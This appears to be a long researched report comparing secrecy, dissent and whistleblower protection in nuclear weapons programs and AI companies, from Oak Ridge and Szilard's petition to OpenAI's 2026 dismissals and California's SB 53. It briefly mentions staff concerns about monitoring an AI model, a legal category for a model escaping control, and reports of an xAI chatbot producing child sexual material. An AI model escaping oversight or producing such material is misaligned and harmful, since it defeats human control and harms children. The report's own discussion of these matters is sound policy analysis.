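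Workers need a clearance to see Restricted Data, which the government grants after investigating their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. The need-to-know rule still limits them to the secrets their own task requires. Workers who lose their clearance usually lose their job as well. Someone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States can go to prison for ten years, or for life if they intended the harm.

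AI companies have new staff sign a confidentiality agreement. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the company takes reasonable steps to guard it. The company can sue a person who leaks it, and deliberate theft is a federal crime. Some companies also restrict information internally. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff on one unreleased model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

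Classification covers information but not opinions. Hugh DeWitt could work at Livermore and criticize it in print, as long as he revealed no secrets. A non-disparagement clause in a contract can go further and forbid criticism, even when the critic relies only on public facts.

The table gives a simplified comparison of who may hear about a hazard when explaining it would reveal a secret.

| Person | Weapons secret | AI company secret |
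|---|---|---|
| Colleague on another project | Only with a clearance and a need-to-know | Usually, unless the project has its own access list |
| Outside safety inspector | Yes, if the Safety Board needs it for its work | Mostly what the company agrees to share |
| Other government official | Only with a clearance and a need-to-know | Sometimes, under laws that protect certain disclosures |
| Family or the public | Not until officials release it | Not unless the company agrees |

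Weapons workers have better inspection arrangements than technology workers, at least on paper. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) says the law gives it a right to information about the weapons themselves when its work requires it. The public gets much less information. For example, the Board published only a summary of its report on Sandia and Kansas City because the full report contains unclassified information that the government still controls.

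### The uranium at Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know everything their job required and nothing else. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project separated the explosive kind of uranium, uranium-235, from the rest, most workers did not know what they were making. Bill Wilcox, a chemist there, knew he was handling uranium. But he could call it only "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

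The Los Alamos physicist Emilio Segrè went to Oak Ridge because the staff there kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong. The Army had at first refused to let him go because its policy was to keep Los Alamos information at Los Alamos. Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* recounts that Segrè saw workers wheeling a container of green uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked, "Won't it explode?"

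A chain reaction starts when enough uranium-235 is close together. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei, but in a small amount of uranium too many neutrons escape. Army officers knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms and that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium, so they saw no danger. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman said that a chain reaction in water needed less than a tenth as much material, then corrected himself to a hundredth, or about 200 grams. Such a reaction would not have exploded like a bomb, but its radiation could have killed people nearby.

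According to Feynman, the Army complained that nobody should have let the information in, because it had upset the staff. Meanwhile, Los Alamos calculated how much uranium Oak Ridge could safely keep together. One group worked on uranium in solution, and Feynman's group on dry powder in boxes. The head of the first group caught pneumonia, so Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge from Nuclear Disaster*, from Explore Oak Ridge, dates the visit to 1944 and places it at the Y-12 plant.

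Feynman found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls. Staff could fix the problems fairly easily by adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and by spacing out the boxes.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them. On J. Robert Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos would otherwise take no responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought it over. In his later book, which the blog post *Debugging the Oak Ridge nuclear plant* (2020) quotes, Feynman says he sat down and told everyone about neutrons.

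The boxes on either side of the wall are a good argument for Feynman's position, because a worker who had memorized a limit for each room could have obeyed both limits and still put too much uranium together.

Even Groves's rule, read literally, should have let the staff hear about neutrons, because they needed to know about them to work safely. But whoever decides what each job requires must understand both the secret and the job. The officers at Oak Ridge didn't know enough physics to see the danger, and the physicists who did were in New Mexico and didn't know how the plant stored its uranium.

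Feynman told this story decades later and is its hero, so he may have embellished some of the details. But the hazard was real. In 1958, uranium solution collected in a drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation. Specialists understood the physics well by then, so knowledge alone was not enough to prevent accidents. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, two Los Alamos physicists who knew the danger well, died after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946.

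A survey at Oak Ridge before Segrè's visit would probably have found little concern about chain reactions, because the workers lacked information they needed to judge the danger. The researchers might have wrongly attributed the lack of concern to trust in managers or to the kind of denial that Akerlof and Dickens described. Any survey of people who work under need-to-know rules could be misread in the same way.

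### Accident reports that designers did not see

Secrecy also kept information from experts, and a security clearance evidently wasn't enough to get it. The Sandia engineers in Schlosser's history had clearances, but they argued for safer bombs without having seen many of the military's accident reports.

A designer who does not know how often weapons burn or fall will misjudge the total danger, even if they understand each safety device perfectly. An engineer might think a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding in any accident. If they knew only of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's public list, and counted one weapon in each, they would put the combined chance of an explosion at about 0.003 percent. With Sandia's longer count, they would get 0.12 percent, nearly 40 times as much, though the many mild incidents in that count exaggerate the difference.

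The engineers could also have learned from the reports which conditions to test for, such as how long a burning bomber stays hot. The military had some reason to be careful with the reports, because an enemy could have learned from them where the weapons were and what had damaged the weapons, but the government already trusted these engineers with the designs.

Information about faults can still be slow to arrive. The DNFSB found problems with how promptly Kansas City, Sandia and Pantex told one another about possible safety concerns with warhead parts. In its summary, the board doesn't attribute these problems to secrecy, and ordinary bureaucracy could be the cause. Vaughan's structural secrecy, in which reports lose detail as they move up an organization, can occur even when nothing is classified.

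### Secrecy as a warning

Some evidence suggests that people take secrecy as a sign that their work is momentous. The introduction to Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) describes recruits who agreed to live behind barbed wire for years and go home only in dire emergencies. Unofficially, they whispered that they had signed on to build the first atomic bombs.

But these recruits may have inferred that the work was important without thinking that it was dangerous to them or to anyone they cared about. When a colleague at Princeton told Feynman about the project, Feynman refused to join and went back to his thesis. About three minutes later, he began to worry that Hitler would get a bomb first. This fear of an external threat was a reason to help build the weapon. Gusterson found that decades later, the clearance process at Livermore made recruits feel like members of an elite.

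Despite the secrecy rules, people at Los Alamos were not very careful with secrets. Construction workers cut a hole in the fence to avoid walking to the gate. Richard Feynman found that he could tip back a locked filing cabinet and pull the papers out from underneath. When Edward Teller said at a meeting that he kept his most important secrets in a desk drawer, Feynman left and emptied the drawer through a gap at the back. After the war, Feynman opened nine cabinets that held a copy of every document in the laboratory's library. All nine had the combination 27-18-28, from the mathematical constant *e*.

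Secrecy seems to make workers careful about what they say, if it makes them careful at all. At Oak Ridge, the rules threatened Wilcox with prison for using the word "uranium", but no one could learn from such a threat to keep the material away from water.

Secrecy is an even weaker sign of danger in a company, because companies also have commercial reasons to hide harmless work. For example, a company might restrict access to all of its hazardous projects, which make up one in ten of the total. If it also restricts 10 percent of the harmless projects, a little over half of the restricted projects are hazardous. If it restricts 80 percent of the harmless ones to keep them from competitors, only about one restricted project in eight is hazardous. That is close to the one in ten among all projects, so an engineer would learn almost nothing about a project's danger from hearing that it was restricted.

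Staff learn more when the company says what a restriction is for. When OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical for hacking, it also said it would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### OpenAI's terms for people who left

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing the equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned.

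Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing this. Within days, OpenAI removed the provision from its exit papers and told former employees it would not enforce it. The company also released most of them from their promise not to criticize it.

In a second complaint in July, insiders said that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures. Transformer also points out that employees who are fired can still lose lucrative future payouts. OpenAI had therefore removed the threat only to shares that people had already earned.

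These terms made it hard to know what former staff thought. An outsider might have assumed that a safety researcher who left and said nothing was not very worried, when the researcher may have been protecting their savings. Colleagues who stayed could miss a warning for the same reason. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wrote the terms to hide a particular hazard. Employers often ask for non-disparagement agreements in exchange for severance pay, but they much less often threaten to take away what a person has already earned.

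Contracts, too, can fail to keep criticism from the public. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical book about the company, but people could still buy it. At a public event in London, she made a show of sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

AI companies also keep some discoveries secret because publishing them could be dangerous. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not name any algorithm.

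The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Both companies are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. People can therefore protect themselves by adopting the new standards, without knowing what is wrong with the old systems.

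In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concerned cryptography that people still relied on, so the company may not have become more secretive in general.

Withholding a method prevents outsiders from checking how serious the problem is. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that researchers with a full attack like the one on HAWK can send out the code and let anyone confirm that it works. In December the public had to rely on official descriptions, which didn't quite match. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), three federal bodies said on December 2 that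 there was no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, a notice from the National Security Agency (NSA) alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, reportedly also wanted the research to stop. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such work at the agency's request. It says Google's research stopped in November and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Axios's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it was unclear whether every company had agreed. It adds that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could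 with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

The NSA disputes at least part of this. On December 8, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was contesting the reports of a requested pause. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the agency could ask for a halt in one field without slowing AI in general. Altman came close to confirming the government's role when he told a podcast that it was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

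Reuters' sources said the pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers. Being told to stop had evidently not convinced all of them that the work was too dangerous to continue.

### Are AI companies adopting the weapons model?

Technology companies have adopted some of the secrecy practices of weapons programs for cryptographic findings. They told the government first, consulted it about what the public could know and kept the details to a small group. The NSA is considering rules that would go much further, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. No law makes a mathematical discovery secret as soon as it is made, the way the Atomic Energy Act does for a bomb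 design.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". But Altman described encryption as a bit of a special case, and OpenAI became more open about other hazards during 2026, when it began to publish reports of models misbehaving.

The argument for secrecy is strongest when publishing details of a danger would help people cause it and defenders need time to respond. A method for breaking codes can't be withdrawn once it is public, and banks and governments can't replace their encryption overnight. The government also has people who can assess the findings. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis, and he thinks the cooperation so far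 looks smart.

The main argument against restricting encryption research is that secrecy works less well for mathematics than for nuclear weapons. A country that learned how a bomb worked still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, whereas a mathematical attack needs only people, computers and perhaps a good AI model. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) describes similar objections from large companies and independent experts. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, although by then both had reportedly paused their own work in this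 area.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to code-breaking and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause would have used up roughly two-thirds of the lead, but a lead in general-purpose models may not carry over to cryptography.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Because it breaks codes, it can benefit from a weakness that the public does not know about, so it may not be the best judge of when to reveal one. Its public warning in December came sooner than the companies had expected, which is some evidence that it took its defensive role seriously.

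Clearances would also leave officials depending on fewer people to tell them when something was wrong, as they already do with warhead parts. AI companies employ many foreign experts, and Reuters' other source said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and be forbidden to see it.

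## Dissent, whistleblowing and retaliation

An employee who reports a danger to a manager without result can go to someone more senior, tell the public or quit. People in weapons work and in technology have done all three, and their reasons show what at least some staff feared. The best-known dissenters in weapons work objected either to how the government would use the bomb in war or to safety problems at a plant.

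### Chicago, 1945

By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago had finished most of its work for the bomb, and its scientists had more time than their colleagues at Los Alamos to think about what would come next. In June, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck sent the War Department a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. The committee expected other countries to be able to build a bomb within a few years. It argued that by attacking without warning, the United States would start an arms race and lose the trust it needed for an agreement to control the weapons. The committee wanted the bomb demonstrated first to representatives of the Allied countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

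A few days later, four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people had signed it by July 17. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves did not pass it to the secretary of war's office until August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman almost certainly never saw it. Groves had long distrusted Szilard and had agents follow him, but most of the other signers seem to have suffered no penalty.

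Meanwhile, at Compton's request, the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, had asked 150 of its scientists on July 12 which of five courses they preferred.

| Preferred course (wording shortened) | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
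| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

These results can be reported as opposition to full military use or as support for it. Of the 150 scientists, 127 (85 percent) wanted something milder than the most effective military use, at least at first, but 131 (87 percent) accepted full use if Japan still refused to surrender. The largest group chose a "military demonstration in Japan", and the question didn't specify whether the target could be a city.

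Daniels did not ask the scientists how dangerous they thought the bomb was. A scientist could have feared an arms race and still chosen the first option, because an invasion of Japan would also have killed a great many people.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared Hitler would get a bomb first. He left in December 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb program. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat wrote that security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and that he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. A box of his papers disappeared on his journey from Los Alamos. His departure did not affect the project, and colleagues who didn't know why he had left could hardly follow his example.

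Historians usually call Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Others had doubts but stayed. Rotblat thought that many of them were curious to see whether the bomb would work or put off the moral question until the war was over, and that a few feared for their careers. This is one colleague's impression, written forty years later.

### A waste plant at Hanford

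Walter Tamosaitis, the engineering manager whose letter led the Safety Board to investigate Hanford, feared an accident at the plant. He worked for URS, a subcontractor, and managed research for the project. He doubted that the planned mixers would keep heavy particles moving inside the tanks. If plutonium settled at the bottom, enough could collect to start a chain reaction, and flammable hydrogen could build up in the sludge.

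At the end of June 2010, when the project was about to declare the mixing problem solved, Tamosaitis presented a list of about fifty unresolved issues. Two days later he was removed from the project. He spent more than a year in a basement office with little to do, and URS laid him off in 2013. The company denied retaliating. In 2015 it paid him $4.1 million to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

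By then the Energy Department had stopped construction on the parts of the plant meant for the most dangerous waste until engineers resolved several technical doubts, including doubts about the mixing. Tamosaitis had raised a specific technical question that engineers could test, and an independent body had the power to take sworn testimony about it. Szilard had no such body to turn to, and his question was whether bombing a city would start an arms race, which nobody could test in advance.

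### How well nuclear workers' protections work

Contractor employees at nuclear sites can complain about retaliation in several ways. Under the Energy Reorganization Act, they have 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the Labor Department hasn't decided within a year, they can take the case to federal court, as Tamosaitis did. The Energy Department has its own complaints program, which covers workers who report a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The Energy Department's inspector general can also investigate.

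*Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening*, a 2016 GAO report, found that the Energy Department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. In 2013 the department had decided that it lacked the authority to enforce a key part of its policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had enforced that part before. It had also done little about contractors whose staff were afraid to speak up, partly because it had never defined what would count as evidence of the problem. GAO considered the contractors' assessments of their own openness unreliable and probably too favorable.

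While the Government Accountability Office (GAO) was working on this review, the contractor at Savannah River fired Sandra Black, who ran its employee concerns program. Black said it fired her for talking to GAO. At the end of 2016, the Department of Energy changed its rules to make clear that it could fine contractors for retaliating over nuclear safety.

Hanford and Pantex make it hard to believe that retaliation was rare, even though there were only two violation notices in 20 years. Sandia staff were still describing retaliation to the Board's investigators nearly a decade after GAO's report.

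### Protests and leaks at technology companies

The Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 may be the Chicago scientists' closest successors in commercial technology. Project Maven was a Pentagon contract under which Google's software helped analyze drone footage. More than 3,000 employees argued in a letter to the chief executive that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and publicly promised not to build AI for weapons.

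Google's staff had more success than the Chicago scientists, probably because the company depended on people who could easily find other jobs. Their protest changed Google's conduct for a few years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, thought the company's products were already causing harm. She copied thousands of pages of internal research, including findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. In 2021 she gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Congress. Harming teenagers does not in itself violate securities law, so her complaints to the SEC accused the company of misleading its investors about what it knew.

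In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they warned of dangers up to human extinction. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism and to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public if that process failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

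The letter grew out of the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who signed it, had refused to promise never to criticize the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports concerned staff, reports that he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. Because few people would risk that much over a danger they didn't believe in, his refusal is stronger evidence of his conviction than a signature on a petition would be, though it doesn't show whether he was right.

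### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager. The two sides disagree about nearly every aspect of the dismissals.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," it said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not publish the details, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

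According to Forlini, the researchers each gave a different account:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the break-in. He said the company told him, but wouldn't put in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't.
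- Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and said he believed that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

In the letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

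Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule on handling information while raising a serious safety concern, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against employees who annoy its managers. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, an outsider can't tell whether that happened here. No outside body has questioned witnesses at OpenAI under oath, as the Board did at Hanford.

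*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation.

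If other employees think Korbak lost his job for talking to an auditor, they will be more careful around auditors, even if OpenAI had a good reason that it can't disclose.

| Case | What people feared | Channel | Personal cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | Surprise use in war and an arms race | Report and petition to the government | Little for most signers | Nothing before Hiroshima |
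| Rotblat, 1944 | A bomb no longer needed against Germany | Resignation, with reasons kept secret | Spying accusations, lost papers | Nothing at the time |
| Tamosaitis, 2010 | Explosion or chain reaction at a plant | Managers, Safety Board, court | His post, then his job | Investigation, partial halt to construction |
| Project Maven, 2018 | Use of AI in war | Letter to the chief executive | About a dozen resigned | Google left, the project continued |
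| Haugen, 2021 | Harm to users | SEC, Congress, press | Career at the company | Influence on British and European law |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Open letter | Kokotajlo risked $2 million | More pressure for legal protection |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Loss of monitoring and outside audits | Disputed, then an open letter | Three jobs | No known change |

### What the record of AI cases contains

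AIWI has published the most complete collection of cases from technology companies. It found more than 70 and chose 22 that concerned AI safety or the leading AI companies. Six of these involve named people, including Haugen and Kokotajlo, and the other 16 rely largely on anonymous sources.

Most of the people named here first tried to raise their concerns inside the company. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain a censored search engine it was planning for China, then resigned. Google later dropped the project. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after executives blocked a paper on the risks of language models, and she says the company fired her. Shane Jones complained to US authorities about violent and sexual pictures from a Microsoft image generator and kept his job. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla in Norway and won two legal cases. AIWI says he received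 about £10,000 and still can't find work.

AIWI reports that all six cases had some effect on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and a case usually becomes well known because it attracts scrutiny. The collection would probably not include an engineer whose warning got no response, or who gave up after one meeting. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on drafts but did not ask the companies for their side.

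Even the effects on law are uncertain. AIWI credits Kokotajlo with significant influence on California's new AI law in its case collection, but says in its newsletter that the direct link is unknown.

The anonymous cases, from March 2025 to February 2026, include serious allegations of danger. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut the time for safety tests on its main models from months to days. More than 30 current and former xAI workers said users had asked the company's chatbot for sexual material involving children, and that the chatbot had sometimes produced it. In another case, OpenAI reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories with internal messages to find out who had access to leaked information, which helps to explain why people want anonymity.

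Other entries in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* have little to do with staff's fears about their product. One is about slow progress in building data centers, and another is about who owned an investment fund. In a case about xAI's military contract, the insider was a former Pentagon official. The totals are also inconsistent, since AIWI's summary attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list has seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

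### Asking staff whether they could speak

AIWI has also surveyed AI company staff. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution. Roughly half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether a concern was serious. More than 90 percent couldn't name an organization that supports whistleblowers. About 55 percent worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, but these employees didn't know that it existed or where to find it. No respondent was confident that the government would understand a concern and act on it.

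Koch didn't say how many people answered. If only ten did, and a quarter of all staff had confidence in the government, there would still be about a 6 percent chance that none of the ten had it. The respondents weren't a random sample. AIWI sent the survey through its own contacts and published an open invitation, so people already worried about whistleblowing were probably more likely to reply.

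An engineer may stay silent about a worry because they can't tell whether it is reasonable. Koch paraphrases one respondent as saying that minor issues risked being escalated into major crises. Another insider, quoted in AIWI's 2025 appeal *Call on AI Companies*, expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

AIWI and Coventry University designed a larger 2026 survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, how staff evaluate concerns, and which channels they would use. No results appear to have been published yet. AIWI says it will publish a report, but there was none among the latest entries in its *Publications* in July.

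The survey's researchers have to promise anonymity to people who fear their employer while keeping out people who don't work there. Nervous engineers might notice that the survey's web page contradicts itself. It says that the survey collects no metadata, but also that the researchers check metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit terms. The publication Transformer noted that reports went through the legal team, which would also defend the company if a dispute over a report reached court. Anthropic later published a policy too.

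In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies what their whistleblowing policies covered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said staff could report breaches of the company's safety framework, as well as credible safety concerns that didn't involve a breach of any specific policy. xAI said its policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. Neither OpenAI nor xAI committed to a deadline for responding to reports. These are the companies' own descriptions of their policies, which may differ from practice, as good written procedures did at Pantex.

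Koch told Transformer that a company he wouldn't name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish these policies.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the most specific protection for AI workers is in a California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, for example if a large developer misleads the public about catastrophic risks or doesn't follow its own published safety framework. Only staff responsible for dealing with "critical safety incidents" are also protected if they report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. The act doesn't make clear who these staff are, so they could be a small safety team or include everyone who works on information security.

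These employees can report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell the board about reports every quarter.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a "large" developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. Employees can also sue for damages, which is probably a greater deterrent. Contractors and outside evaluators get no clear protection, although companies often rely on them for safety tests. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, tested GPT-4 as an outside evaluator and says OpenAI dropped him from the project after he took his concerns to its board.

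SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if his account is correct. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so talking to it may not count as protected reporting.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would protect people, including contractors, who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Companies could not make staff waive this protection.

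Until it passes, AI workers outside California depend mostly on older laws that were not written for them. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes the SEC's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The program paid out only $60 million in 2025, far less than in earlier years. It is useful to someone whose employer has lied to investors about AI, but much less useful to someone whose employer has described a dangerous product honestly.

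The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act from August 2026. It covers contractors and former staff, and relatives who suffer retaliation at work. The EU's AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in late 2025. Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that American staff might use it if they can't find an expert official in the United States. But the directive, too, mainly protects people who report a breach of a rule.

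### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws were first written to cover reports of wrongdoing, such as fraud or pollution above a legal limit. A court can decide whether such a law protects an employee by comparing the report with the rule the employer supposedly broke. The signers of Right to Warn had no such rule to cite, because no law in 2024 limited how dangerous an AI model could be. Their employers might have been creating a terrible risk without breaking any law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls the failure to cover such risks the most important gap in California's older law.

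SB 53 closes part of the gap, because a report of a catastrophic risk doesn't have to involve a violation. But the risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. On LawAI's reading, this clause doesn't cover cyberattacks that a person directs. It therefore wouldn't cover an engineer's fear that criminals will use a new model to shut down hospital computers, even if the attack could kill more than 50 patients.

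The engineer must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the threshold, which can be very hard to judge for a new technology with no accident record. The half of AIWI's respondents who doubted their own judgment would presumably hesitate to report. Nuclear workers, by contrast, can report a danger under the Energy Department's program without estimating how many people it could kill.

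Legislators had reasons to keep the protections narrow. A supporter who worked on the bill told the San Francisco Public Press that companies worried about trade secrets, and that some employees might use broad protections unfairly. An employee can more easily claim that a product is dangerous than that the company broke a rule. If the law protected every claim of danger, a company could struggle to dismiss someone who had a bad reason for publishing its security plans. The critical commentary *More on SB 53* suggests that AI laws contain whistleblower clauses because the leading companies have always seen their work as potentially catastrophic, and their employees absorbed that belief.

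Neither the nuclear rules nor SB 53 would do much to protect a scientist who objected today as Szilard did. His objection was to a lawful government decision about the use of a weapon, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. An engineer who objected to a military contract, as Google engineers did over Project Maven, would still depend mainly on colleagues, the press and the chance of finding another job.

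### Why counting cases doesn't measure fear

A whistleblowing case enters the record only if someone sees a danger, decides to speak, and is then noticed by whoever compiles the record. Comparing industries or companies by their number of recorded whistleblowers can therefore mislead.

Suppose two companies have 5,000 employees each. At the first, 10 percent think the product is dangerous, and one in 250 of them goes public. At the second, 40 percent think so, but they are more frightened of losing their jobs, and only one in 1,000 of them goes public. Two people go public at each company, although four times as many are worried at the second.

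A company may have no whistleblowers because it listens to its staff and fixes problems, or because its staff are too afraid to speak. The signatures on Szilard's 1945 petition came from Chicago, not Los Alamos. Edward Teller received a copy at Los Alamos but, by his account, Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating it. Someone counting signatures by laboratory might therefore conclude that nobody at Los Alamos had doubts, when hardly anyone there had a chance to sign.

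Public cases also leave out people who quit quietly. In Doteveryone's 2019 survey, nearly one in five of the British technology workers who had seen a worrying decision said they left their company as a result, and probably few of those departures became public.

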